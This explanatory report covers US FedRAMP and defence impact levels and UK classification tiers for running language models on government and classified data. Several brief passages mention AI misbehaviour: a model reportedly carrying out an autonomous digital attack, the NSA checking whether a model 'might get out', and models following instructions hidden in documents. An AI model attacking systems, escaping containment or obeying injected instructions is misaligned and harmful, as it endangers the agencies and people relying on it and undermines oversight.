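| Desktop app and coding tools | Chat, work and coding modes, automations and built-in plug-ins, in a special configuration | Any feature outside that configuration |

An agency's software must send its API requests to a separate government address. If a certified account sends a request to the commercial address, OpenAI returns an error. That check can catch a programmer's mistake, but it doesn't stop an employee from opening ChatGPT with a personal account.

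None of the listed API methods fine-tunes a model or converts documents into the numbers that a vector index stores. If the ministry wanted its assistant to retrieve passages from its personnel files, it would probably have to keep the index in another system, with its own authorization, and send the relevant passages to OpenAI with each question. OpenAI says that it does not train models on these customers' data, so the priority condition about training has little effect here for now.

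The list of features has changed quickly. In October, OpenAI supported only its command-line coding tool for most desktop users. By November, it listed a desktop app that could also carry out work tasks and run automations. The models change too. The offering had GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 by August (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). OpenAI adds features through FedRAMP's process for notifying customers of significant changes.

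Agencies can check what falls within the authorization boundary. The *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require providers to publish a detailed list of the services covered. Since 2 November, the FedRAMP Marketplace has also listed the outside suppliers' products within the assessed scope and shown which of them lack FedRAMP certification. If a provider sends conversation logs to another company's monitoring tool, agencies can look for that tool in the Marketplace listing.

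### Evidence about the service and evidence about the model

The themes of the indicators give a fair idea of what FedRAMP examines. *FedRAMP 20x Moderate Pilot active* lists cloud architecture, service configuration, identity and access, logging and monitoring, and change management among them. Evidence in these areas helps an agency judge whether an outsider could break into the provider's servers or a former employee still has a working account.

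A FedRAMP authorization is much less useful for judging what the model will write for a user who has signed in properly. OpenAI's announcement of its Moderate certification describes security indicators, automated validation and continuing visibility into how OpenAI operates the service. It reports no test of whether the models repeat memorized text, follow instructions hidden in a document or misstate a leave balance. An agency concerned about these problems should look for separate evidence or run its own tests.

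Kelley reports that GPT-5.6 became available to agencies only weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. The attack concerned the model's behaviour, so an agency could learn little about whether it might happen again from good access controls on OpenAI's servers.

FedRAMP's rules on incidents have a similar emphasis. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes a definition covering incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. That would seem to include an assistant showing one agency's files to another agency. It is less clear whether the definition covers an assistant that shows a clerk a colleague's medical notes because the clerk's own agency set up access badly. The provider might reasonably answer that its service worked as the agency had configured it.

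### Other providers

Several other companies have certified services. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first to earn Class C under the full 20x rules. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* listing puts Google's chatbot in Class B (Low). Anthropic says Claude for Government and the Claude models on two larger companies' clouds are at the High level.

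| Service | Level | Route |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform (OpenAI) | Class C (Moderate) | 20x pilot |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Class C (Moderate) | Full 20x |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | Class B (Low) | 20x pilot |
| Claude for Government (Anthropic) | Class D (High) | Rev5 |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock, in Amazon's government cloud | Class D (High) | Rev5 |
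| Claude on Google Vertex AI, with Assured Workloads | Class D (High) | Rev5 |
| Claude Enterprise (Anthropic) | None | None |

The High services must have used the older route, since nobody can yet get a Class D certification through 20x. FedRAMP plans to pilot one in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. Anthropic has also begun the 20x process, but its Marketplace entry is still uncertified, according to FedRAMP.

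Services in the same class can differ a good deal. Perplexity offers live web search inside its certified environment, while OpenAI's certified ChatGPT can search only stored pages. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) describes a desktop version in which the model runs in the High environment but the conversation history stays on the agency's own device. The agency is then largely responsible for protecting that history.

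A listing also doesn't show how many agencies have accepted the risk of using a product. The Marketplace records one agency authorization letter for OpenAI's service and two for Google's. According to Will, FedRAMP says that agencies already use pilot-certified products widely, but that it lacks the data to show this in the Marketplace.

### Why the certification belongs to a service

Anthropic points out that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, whereas AI models are software components. This is why Claude Enterprise can have no certification while Claude for Government has one at the High level, even though Anthropic updates the government product with its latest commercial models. The same weights could produce the same answer in both, but the services differ in who can reach the servers, where the logs go, how long the provider keeps conversations, and what it has promised to do with them.

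People easily lose sight of this because the public and government versions of a product often share a name. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were marked "for official use only", according to TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT* (2026), so they were not classified.

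The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had blocked ChatGPT for its employees. Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* reports that Gottumukkala asked CISA's IT office for special access soon after he arrived. His uploads to ChatGPT then set off security alerts, and TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* describes a department-level review of whether he had exposed federal information.

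If the report is accurate, this was spillage of unclassified information. Gottumukkala had what CISA described as short-term, limited permission to use the tool, but a person's permission to use a website does not authorize the website to hold government documents.

OpenAI's FedRAMP certification would not have changed this. ChatGPT Enterprise had been certified for 18 days when Politico published its story, but the public version was outside the certification's boundary and would have been even if both versions had run the same model.

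Getting the documents back is a separate problem. In a letter of 5 February, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for a list of everything Gottumukkala had uploaded. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents, and if not, why not. An agency using a certified service can at least settle the retention rules beforehand.

### Is faster approval a good idea?

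One argument for faster authorization is that delay has its own risks. As in Canada, staff who lack an approved tool may turn to the public one, and Gottumukkala asked for an exception to use it. A chatbot certified a year late may also already be obsolete. In its August 2025 announcement, GSA said that 20x had cut approval from months to a few weeks. Automated checks can also show how a service is running today, whereas a long written plan may describe a system that the provider has since changed.

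OpenAI says it did not have to choose between speed and rigour. That is plausible for what the indicators measure, since a program can check thousands of settings faster and more often than an assessor can. The change of route makes less difference for the model's behaviour, because agencies would not have learned much about that from a longer description of access controls either.

Critics doubt that FedRAMP can still check what it receives. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, reports that the programme has very few staff, that former employees regard it as little more than a rubber stamp, and that the companies under evaluation pay the assessors. FedRAMP (2025) planned to assess the first three priority AI services itself. This would remove the conflict of interest over payment, but the same office would both assess the services and decide whether to authorize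 them. FedRAMP had also promised providers on the priority list extra support to encourage agencies to adopt their products, which is an awkward role for an assessor.

The best-known failures come from the older route. ProPublica found that FedRAMP had authorized a Microsoft government cloud, GCC High, despite a "lack of confidence in assessing" its security. In another investigation, it found that Microsoft had used staff in China for years to help maintain a government cloud with Moderate approval. More paperwork is therefore not a reliable remedy. The GCC High case suggests that FedRAMP finds it hard to refuse a product that agencies want, and the pressure to adopt AI quickly can only make refusal harder.

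### Where the personnel files fall

By the same reasoning as in Canada, the files rate Moderate for confidentiality and integrity and Low for availability, which makes the whole system Moderate under the US rule. A civilian agency with similar files could therefore consider OpenAI's or Perplexity's certified service, but not Gemini for Government, which is certified only at Low.

Aggregating the files could raise that level. If a leak of all 10,000 might have severe or catastrophic effects, the ministry would need a High service. If the collection met the test for classification, no FedRAMP certification would be enough.

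OpenAI describes its FedRAMP offering as suitable for agencies' internal data in civilian workloads. The US Department of Defense would also need a service with a defence impact level, which builds on the FedRAMP assessment and adds requirements.

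## How do US defence impact levels decide where a model may run?

The US Defense Department gives each cloud service that holds its data an impact level (IL), based on the most sensitive information the service may hold. The level determines which network the service connects to, which other customers may share its hardware, who may maintain it, and therefore where a language model may run. It has little effect on what the model may tell a signed-in user.

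The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, defines the impact levels. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) lists four, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6.

| Level | Data | Network for defence users | Separation from other customers | Provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and some low-sensitivity unclassified information that is not CUI | Internet | None beyond FedRAMP's requirements | No citizenship limit; Tier 1 check |
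| IL4 | CUI and other unclassified mission data | Usually NIPRNet | Strong separation by software | US persons; Tier 2 check |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Usually NIPRNet | Federal customers only, physically separate from all others | US persons; Tier 2 check, or Tier 4 with access to customers' data |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet | Dedicated infrastructure for federal customers, in a building approved for classified work | US citizens; Tier 3 check and Secret clearance, or Tier 5 for some jobs |

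NIPRNet is the department's network for unclassified work and has guarded gateways to the internet. SIPRNet is its separate network for Secret work. US persons include permanent residents as well as citizens. The tiers are grades of background investigation. Tiers 1, 2 and 4 are for public trust positions, and Tiers 3 and 5 are for national security positions.

The impact levels don't match the classification levels one for one. The official responsible for controlled unclassified information (CUI) chooses whether it goes to IL4 or IL5. IL5 is compulsory only for national security systems, which support work such as intelligence or military command and may be entirely unclassified. Confidential information has no impact level of its own and goes to IL6 with Secret information. The impact levels don't cover Top Secret information.

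### What each level demands of a provider

A commercial cloud at IL4 or IL5 may also be reachable from the internet, so DISA requires a guarded access point between it and NIPRNet. A defence computer can send a request to the cloud and receive the reply, but the access point blocks traffic that starts in the cloud unless somebody has specifically authorized it. A chatbot can work within this rule because it only replies to prompts. A cloud-hosted assistant that fetches documents from the department's own file servers would need specific authorization.

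Physical separation is expensive for language models because they run on scarce, costly chips. At IL4, a provider may run defence and commercial prompts on the same hardware if software keeps them strictly apart. At IL5, it has to set chips aside for federal customers, even if those chips sit idle at night. DISA's text isn't entirely consistent, since another passage allows separation by software at IL5. DISA has marked the IL5 rules as under review.

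Approval takes two steps. DISA first grants a provisional authorization to a particular service, and then an official in the organization that wants to use it accepts the risk for the organization's data. A chatbot running in somebody else's IL5 cloud inherits the cloud's protections, but DISA still has to assess the chatbot itself before it reaches IL5.

DISA builds on FedRAMP authorizations. A FedRAMP authorization at Moderate or High is enough for IL2. For IL4, DISA adds its own requirements to the Moderate baseline, and for IL5 and IL6 it adds them to the High baseline. A defence organization must also sponsor the provider at these three levels, whereas FedRAMP 20x has dropped sponsorship. A Class C certification like the one for ChatGPT Enterprise therefore isn't enough for IL4. It may not automatically qualify a service for IL2 either, because DISA's January 2025 rules predate 20x and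 list only two older kinds of FedRAMP authorization as acceptable.

DISA also lets providers use the data only as their contract allows, and forbids them to mine it for other purposes. But a provider owns its logs of how customers use the service, unless the parties agree otherwise in the contract. If a chatbot's usage log includes the full text of prompts, both rules seem to apply to the log, so a careful customer would specify in the contract which one governs.

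### Top Secret and the label "IL7"

For data above Secret, DISA refers defence organizations to cloud services that the intelligence community has approved. Those services follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' policy on authorizing computer systems, instead of DISA's guide.

Announcements in 2026 have also mentioned an "IL7", which isn't in DISA's January 2025 guide and has no settled public definition. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes IL7 as the strictest level, covering Top Secret and other highly sensitive information. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that IL6 and IL7 networks both hold information up to Secret. DefenseScoop's account is more plausible, since IL6 already covers Secret and a seventh level would otherwise have no obvious purpose. But the label alone doesn't show who may maintain such a service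 or whether IL7 is just another name for the intelligence-community route.

### NIPRGPT and Azure OpenAI

The Air Force ran one of the earlier chatbots for defence staff, NIPRGPT, on the unclassified network. It used retrieval, so people could upload documents and ask about them. According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), the system was at IL5 and had protections for CUI. Users nevertheless could not enter any of the following:

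- classified information
- export-controlled information, including data under the US arms-trade rules
- information protected by the Privacy Act
- personally identifiable information
- health information protected by federal law

Much of the personal and health information on this list would ordinarily count as CUI, which IL5 is meant to hold. The Air Force attributed the exclusions to regulation and to the system's protection mechanisms. A security authorization doesn't necessarily meet the requirements of privacy and health law. The impact level therefore set an upper limit on the data allowed in the system, and the terms of use allowed much less.

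Colleagues could not see the documents in a user's NIPRGPT workspace unless the user shared them, but the system logged every interaction, and users consented to government monitoring when they signed in. The Air Force also warned users that combining data could raise its sensitivity, and told them to consider whether their inputs might become classified as a compilation. Users had to make that judgement themselves, whereas in Canada's procedure a committee makes it in advance.

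A Defense Department red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested both NIPRGPT's infrastructure and its models. That testing went further than the evidence behind a FedRAMP certification, which mostly covers the service. But the Air Force treats details of NIPRGPT's architecture and accreditation as CUI, so outsiders can't judge how well the models did.

Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft service that lets customers build applications on OpenAI's models, which run inside Microsoft's own clouds. Microsoft has separate clouds for unclassified government work, Secret and Top Secret. According to *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025), the service gained approval at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 in September 2024. DISA authorized it for IL6 in early February 2025, and it was authorized in the Top Secret cloud under Directive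 503, also in early 2025.

An agency could therefore run OpenAI's models on Secret data more than a year before the best-known announcements about AI on classified networks. Someone first had to build an application on the service and get it authorized, because the agency couldn't just open ChatGPT there. The data company Palantir was among the early users in both the Secret and Top Secret clouds.

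### GenAI.mil

The department launched GenAI.mil, a single portal for commercial chatbots, on 9 December 2025. It started with Google's Gemini for Government, at IL5. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff in an email, quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, that the portal was available to all military personnel, civilians and contractors. By February, the Air Force was "phasing out legacy AI systems" (Breaking Defense, 2026), presumably including NIPRGPT.

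Adding a second model took much longer. OpenAI announced on 9 February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that ChatGPT was coming to the portal. In June, an OpenAI official expected it in early July, but it went live on 31 August as ChatGPT Mil. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, described it as accredited for CUI at IL5.

Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) explains some of the delay. A former defence official called the preparation "arduous". It meant finding computing power, tracking users and their security conditions, compiling the data the model would use, and anticipating what people would ask. DISA built the environment, while the National Security Agency looked for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. DISA's published cloud requirements do not cover the risk of a model getting out, which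 concerns the model's own behaviour.

An agreement to provide a model can be mistaken for a working service, as happened with Grok on GenAI.mil. Breaking Defense reported in February that the portal had added Grok three days before Christmas. Nextgov wrote in August that officials had signed an agreement in December but had announced no formal deployment since. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that staff could use both Grok and ChatGPT at IL5 as of 31 August, eight months after the agreement.

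### The agreements for classified networks

In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks, at IL6 and IL7. The announcement uses the future tense, stating that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products. DefenseScoop found it unclear whether all eight already had authorization, and the department did not answer its questions.

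The eight companies were probably at different stages. Microsoft had held an IL6 authorization for Azure OpenAI for over a year. A company with no authorized service would still have needed dedicated infrastructure, cleared staff and DISA's assessment. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the group deliberately mixed open models, proprietary models and infrastructure, so some of the companies may contribute hardware or hosting rather than a chatbot.

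GenAI.mil may eventually reach the same networks. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, told Federal News Network (*DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026) that the department wanted to extend the portal from IL5 to IL6 and IL7. But the announcements of ChatGPT and Grok three months later covered only IL5.

At least one commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, was in use on classified networks. DefenseScoop reported that it reached the department's classified work through Palantir and was the only model from GenAI.mil's original partners to do so. The department ordered its removal after a dispute over contract terms. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was close to finished and mentioned early deployments of other models tuned for military use. The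 department doesn't seem to have published a list of which models run at which level.

| Service | Level | Data it may hold | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, unclassified government cloud | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | CUI | Authorized September 2024 |
| Azure OpenAI, Secret cloud | IL6 | Up to Secret | Authorized February 2025 |
| Azure OpenAI, Top Secret cloud | Directive 503 | Up to Top Secret | Authorized early 2025 |
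| NIPRGPT | IL5 | CUI, except personal, health and export-controlled data | Running in July 2025; probably since retired |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | IL5 | CUI | Running since December 2025 |
| ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | IL5 | CUI | Running since August 2026 |
| Products of the eight companies | IL6 and IL7 | Secret, and probably higher | Agreements signed by May 2026; no public list of running services |

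### Getting a model onto an isolated network

An IL6 cloud is a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet, as Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* explains. Nobody on that network can reach a model on the developer's usual servers, so a copy of the model has to come to the network. DISA's guide is about clouds in general and doesn't describe this process for models, but its requirements and ordinary engineering practice imply roughly these steps:

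1. The provider builds a second cloud. DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one, on dedicated machines in a building approved for Secret material.
2. The developer picks one version of the model and packages its weights with the software that runs them. The weights are just large files, so copying them is easy.
3. Staff check the package for tampering and malicious code, then carry it across on a disk or through a device that passes data in only one direction. The "no write down" rule allows this, since unclassified weights are moving up to a Secret system. The disk should then stay there, because used IL6 storage may not go back to work at a lower level.
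4. Engineers replace the outside services that the product relies on. A commercial chatbot may call other systems to sign users in, search the web, filter content or report errors. Each of these needs a local copy, or the feature has to go. Users sign in with a SIPRNet hardware token instead of a company account.
5. DISA assesses the service, and the organization that wants it authorizes its own use.
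6. Logs stay on the Secret side. Management and monitoring run over SIPRNet or from the provider's own dedicated Secret systems, so only cleared staff can read an error report that quotes a user's question.
7. For each update, the developer sends a new package and staff repeat the checks.

Once the model is in place, no prompt or answer goes back to the developer, so the developer cannot read government secrets or train on them, which is the main worry about commercial AI. The isolated copy also keeps working if the developer's service goes down.

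The same isolation makes the model harder to maintain. A developer normally learns about faults and misuse from its own monitoring and can fix a problem for all users within hours. On SIPRNet, the developer relies on a small number of cleared staff, who may not be the people who trained the model. If researchers discover a new attack, the isolated copy remains vulnerable until someone brings a fix onto the network.

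Isolated copies of a model are also likely to be out of date. ChatGPT Mil took more than six months to reach even the unclassified network, and in that time OpenAI's FedRAMP offering moved to a newer model. A provider could speed up later updates by agreeing on a standard procedure with DISA, but each new model may behave differently from the last, which is a reason to test it again.

### What users can and cannot do

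ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up with instructions for a repeated task. Other features are to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps data inside its own environment and doesn't use it to train OpenAI's models. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the Air Force's Personnel Center, lists three reasoning modes for Grok, along with workspaces, long-running projects and reusable "playbooks".

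For writing and document work at IL5, staff now have tools close to the commercial products. They can also build agents, and the portal's users had deployed hundreds of thousands by May. The largest differences from those products are in what the software can connect to. The Air Force stressed that NIPRGPT had no access to systems outside its authorized boundaries. SIPRNet has no connection to the public web, so live web search is impossible there and a plug-in for an outside product would fail.

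The purpose of the work matters too. OpenAI and defence officials told Nextgov that they didn't want GenAI.mil's models used for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power for combat use. The IL6 and IL7 agreements, however, cover any "lawful operational use".

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that access to several models helps users because they can compare answers and see that the systems differ. She also wanted the department to train people against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. An impact level doesn't protect against this bias, and an analyst at IL6 may even trust a wrong answer more because the system is approved for Secret.

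A user will eventually paste a Secret paragraph into an IL5 chatbot, which is called spillage. The traditional remedy is to wipe or destroy the disk, but DISA says this is impractical in a cloud, where copies move between machines that many customers share. The preferred remedy is cryptographic erasure, which means storing data encrypted and deleting the key. Providers of finished software must give customers tools to do this for individual files or records, and the clean-up must include backups.

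For a chatbot, those tools would have to find the paragraph in the conversation history, the uploaded file, the vector index, the caches and the logs. Erasing one file's key does not make a passage unreadable if the software has already copied it into an index under a different key.

### Where the ministry's assistant could run

The personnel files are CUI with a Moderate rating, which points to IL4. DISA cautions that some kinds of CUI, such as privacy information, need a further assessment at that level. For extra protection, the ministry could choose IL5, where both GenAI.mil and Azure OpenAI are available.

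The impact level doesn't determine whether a service will accept the files. NIPRGPT was at IL5 but would not have accepted any of them, because they contain personal and medical details. The ministry would have to check the terms of whichever service it chose. GenAI.mil is also an awkward fit, because it is built for individual users who upload their own documents, and the ministry wants one assistant that searches a shared collection. The ministry could build that assistant on Azure OpenAI and Microsoft's search service, which indexes an organization's data for retrieval.

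The 500 Secret reports need IL6. For these, the ministry is better off than it would be in Canada, because it could reuse DISA's authorization of Azure OpenAI in the Secret cloud and assess and authorize only its own application.

However, IL6 doesn't separate North's reports from East's. DISA requires only software separation between different organizations' Secret work on the same cloud, and all three groups belong to one ministry. The ministry could set up three applications, each with its own index and user list, and let them share one copy of the model, since the weights don't change. The commander who belongs to both North and East would then have to ask each application and compare the answers by hand. A single application could make the comparison, but its own access checks would have to keep each group's reports from users outside that group.

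The ministry could also put everything at IL6, which accepts unclassified information too, but its clerks would then need access to a Secret system, as in Canada. If the personnel files together revealed enough to become Secret as a compilation, the ministry would have to use IL6, and clerks without clearances could not search the full collection.

Two installations seem more practical, with the personnel assistant on NIPRNet and the report assistant on SIPRNet. If analysts need some personnel files, the ministry can copy them up to the Secret side. But any answer an analyst gets there has to stay on SIPRNet until somebody reviews it and approves its release, even if it contains only a colleague's posting date.

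## How does the UK apply OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET to language models?

The UK classifies all government information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Civil servants already use language models widely at OFFICIAL, under rules that vary by department. Much less is public about language models at SECRET and TOP SECRET.

The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) defines each tier by the harm a leak would do, as in Canada and the United States, but also by who is likely to try to get the information.

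| Tier | Definition | Expected attackers | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | Most public-sector information; a compromise could do no more than moderate damage | A broad range, including insiders, activists, criminals, competent hackers and states | Pre-employment check |
| SECRET | Very sensitive information; a compromise could threaten life or seriously damage security, foreign relations or financial stability, or impede investigations of serious crime | Sophisticated, determined and well-funded groups, including capable states | Security Check |
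| TOP SECRET | Exceptionally sensitive information that directly supports the national security of the UK or its allies | Advanced hostile states that make this information a priority and combine technical attacks with human agents | Developed Vetting |

Foreign intelligence services may target OFFICIAL information too, and the Cabinet Office accepts that some may succeed. It aims for "proportionate rather than guaranteed protection" at that tier. SECRET information needs defences against attacks designed for a specific target, so the policy calls for secure networks on dedicated physical infrastructure. A chatbot on an ordinary commercial cloud, which many customers share, can therefore be suitable for OFFICIAL but not for SECRET.

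### Why OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is not a tier

OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is OFFICIAL information with an extra marking, though people often talk about it as a fourth tier between OFFICIAL and SECRET. The tier stays the same because the expected attackers are the same, but staff have to be more careful about who sees the information. The marking is for information that the government doesn't intend to publish, that would interest attackers, activists or the media, and that would probably do moderate damage if it leaked.

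Under *Guidance 1.1*, which covers work at OFFICIAL, staff should keep few copies of OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information and save it only in folders where everyone with access needs to know it. Retrieval fits this advice badly because the vector index is another copy, which every user of the assistant can search. A department could build a check that applies each folder's access list to the passages taken from it.

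Other markings further restrict who may read a document at any tier. RECIPIENTS ONLY limits it to named people, though the Cabinet Office notes that handling instructions like this add no technical protection. Descriptors such as PERSONAL DATA indicate legal duties, and codewords cover particular assets or events.

### How much the department decides

All government information is OFFICIAL unless it belongs in a higher tier, so OFFICIAL covers both press releases and documents that would interest a foreign intelligence service. Whoever creates the information judges the likely threat and harm, then chooses the markings and controls. The department's security advisers may set stricter controls than the national minimum, but not weaker ones.

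A buyer learns less from a supplier's statement that a product is "suitable for OFFICIAL" than from a FedRAMP class. A US agency can tell from a FedRAMP class or a defence impact level which common requirements the provider had to meet. The UK also has a table of minimum controls for each tier, but the minimum for OFFICIAL has to suit information as different as a canteen menu and a medical note, so the department decides much of what a particular assistant needs.

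This flexibility lets a department quickly approve a useful tool for harmless text without protecting everything as if it were a medical record. But it also allows two departments to reach opposite conclusions about the same text and the same product, as they have with language models.

### From the 2023 ban to the current rules

The first government-wide rule came in June 2023, when the Central Digital and Data Office's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* told staff never to enter into ChatGPT or similar tools any information that was classified or sensitive, or that revealed what the government intended to do. Taken literally, "classified" would cover even routine government information, which is OFFICIAL, but the guidance's examples suggest a narrower ban. Staff could summarize a published article or get help with code for a public website, but they couldn't ask for a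 paper on a new policy, because the prompt would reveal the policy.

The ban applied to public tools. The guidance's examples of acceptable use included an analysis of obstetrics reports, which a team had run on a government server without data that could identify patients.

The *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (His Majesty's Government) (2024) replaced this guidance in January 2024 and organized its security advice by where the model runs. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) kept that approach and made the rule for public applications much clearer. Staff must not enter official information unless the government has published it or cleared it for publication.

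The Playbook tells departments that use AI features inside paid products to study the product's architecture and the vendor's safeguards, and to consult their security teams. A department that hosts a model itself keeps its data in an environment it controls, but becomes responsible for securing and updating the model. Managed services such as Azure OpenAI are a middle option, running a commercial model in a private instance for the customer.

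The advice on training is less consistent. One of the *AI Playbook Posters* tells staff not to train tools on private or sensitive data. The Playbook itself lets departments fine-tune models on their private data with extra controls, but warns that a model can't preserve the access restrictions on its training documents.

It isn't clear how much of the Playbook still applies. On 20 March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, told Parliament that a website called the AI Knowledge Hub "supersedes" it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But *Guidance for AI adoption*, a government timeline, describes the Hub as bringing together guidance such as the Playbook. The ten principles on the Hub are short and contain no rule for any classification tier. For security and data handling, they refer staff to their own organisation's policies. Contributors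 to the Hub are asked for practical summaries "instead of authoritative or comprehensive guidance", which suggests that it isn't meant to set binding rules.

Departments therefore set the rules that matter day to day. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) publishes a table of which data staff may put into which tools in *Using data with AI*. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)'s *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026, requires staff to get a governance board's approval before they use personal data, or anything OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above, with any AI tool.

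| Rules | Public tools | Paid services in the department's tenancy | Models the department hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidance | Nothing classified, sensitive or revealing of government intent | No specific rule | Accepted in one example |
| 2024 framework | Train staff on what they may enter | Consult the security team | Allowed; the department must secure the model |
| 2025 Playbook | Only published or cleared information | Check the vendor's safeguards and consult the security team | Allowed; the department must secure the model |
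| 2026 Knowledge Hub | Follow the organisation's policies | Follow the organisation's policies | Follow the organisation's policies |
| Defra | OFFICIAL, with chat history and model training turned off | Up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE; personal data after a formal privacy assessment | OFFICIAL; nothing more sensitive by default |
| DWP | Board approval for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or personal data | The same | The same |

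A tenancy is a customer's own separate area within a provider's cloud.

Defra's rule for public tools is looser than the Playbook's, since most OFFICIAL information is unpublished. It also conflicts with a ministerial answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, that the department's staff may not use public or consumer AI tools for official business. Given this conflict, officials have good reason to ask before pasting anything into a public tool.

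Defra is also stricter about models on infrastructure it controls than about Microsoft's Copilot. Defra's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* says the web version of Copilot has the same protection as the department's email and documents. A model that a project team has just set up probably hasn't had the same scrutiny. The department tells staff to consult its AI team before using a hosted model for anything sensitive, so the stricter default can change.

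If an official pastes an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE file into a public chatbot, the UK treats this as a compromise. The Cabinet Office's definition of compromise includes unauthorized exposure to a system or device, so the official has to report the incident even if no outsider has read the file.

### Trials and tools at OFFICIAL

In the largest trial so far, 20,000 staff in 12 organisations had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot from September to December 2024. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The Ministry of Defence did not take part.

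Copilot uses retrieval with the permissions of the person asking, so it should find only documents that person could already open. The Government Digital Service warned that it can expose old mistakes in those permissions. If somebody left a folder of disciplinary records open to the whole department, few people would find it by browsing, but Copilot could quote from it in answering an innocent question. The trial doesn't establish a single national limit on how sensitive Copilot's data can be. Defra allows data up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, but only on the department's own laptops or virtual desktops.

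The government has also built its own tools, in a package called Humphrey. UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service* describes what they do:

- Redbox answers questions about documents and summarizes them.
- Minute transcribes meetings.
- Parlex searches parliamentary debates.
- Lex helps with legal research.
- Another tool analyses responses to public consultations.

The classification tier matters a great deal for Minute, which departments use in meetings with ministers, but little for Parlex and Lex when they search published debates and laws. UKAuthority calls Minute "secure", but officials can't tell from that word whether they may use it for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE discussions.

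According to the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT*, the department's staff had no language model they could use up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE until it adapted Redbox. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran another version of Redbox, which had 2,000 users across three organisations by February 2025. DSIT barred users from uploading personally identifiable information, so a personnel clerk couldn't have used it for staff files.

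The central team retired its Redbox code in December 2025. By then, the trade department had changed its copy so much that it renamed the tool DBT Assist (Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to Assist*). The department designed DBT Assist around staff who handle OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material.

The same department hosts open models such as Llama for data analysis. In *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, Lambert (2025) describes a private network, isolated from the public internet, where 15 users tried the models without critical problems. She mentions trade negotiations and companies' personal data as reasons to avoid public tools, but doesn't state the system's classification. The main difficulty was the cost of the chips, so the department's teams share them.

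### What is public about SECRET and TOP SECRET

The classification policy doesn't forbid language models at SECRET. Defra bans AI tools for SECRET and TOP SECRET material, but its ban covers only one civilian department and the tools it has. Even if DWP's phrase "or above" lets a board approve SECRET data, the department would still need a suitable network, because approval wouldn't turn an OFFICIAL system into a SECRET one.

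The Ministry of Defence has moved more than 400 OFFICIAL workloads to public cloud, and its cloud roadmap calls for faster change at SECRET and TOP SECRET. In September 2025, the ministry gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract for a "sovereign cloud", which gives the UK more control over its data (Google Cloud, 2025). SC Media's *UK MoD strikes £400M cloud deal with Google* reports that the cloud will use UK data centres, support defence intelligence and help British agencies share information with partners such as the United States.

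John Healey, then Defence Secretary, called the project "world-leading secret tech", but that phrase doesn't establish that the cloud has approval for SECRET. The uses SC Media describes make a high classification tier likely. Google Cloud's announcement mentions AI technologies only in general terms and doesn't name a model that analysts can use.

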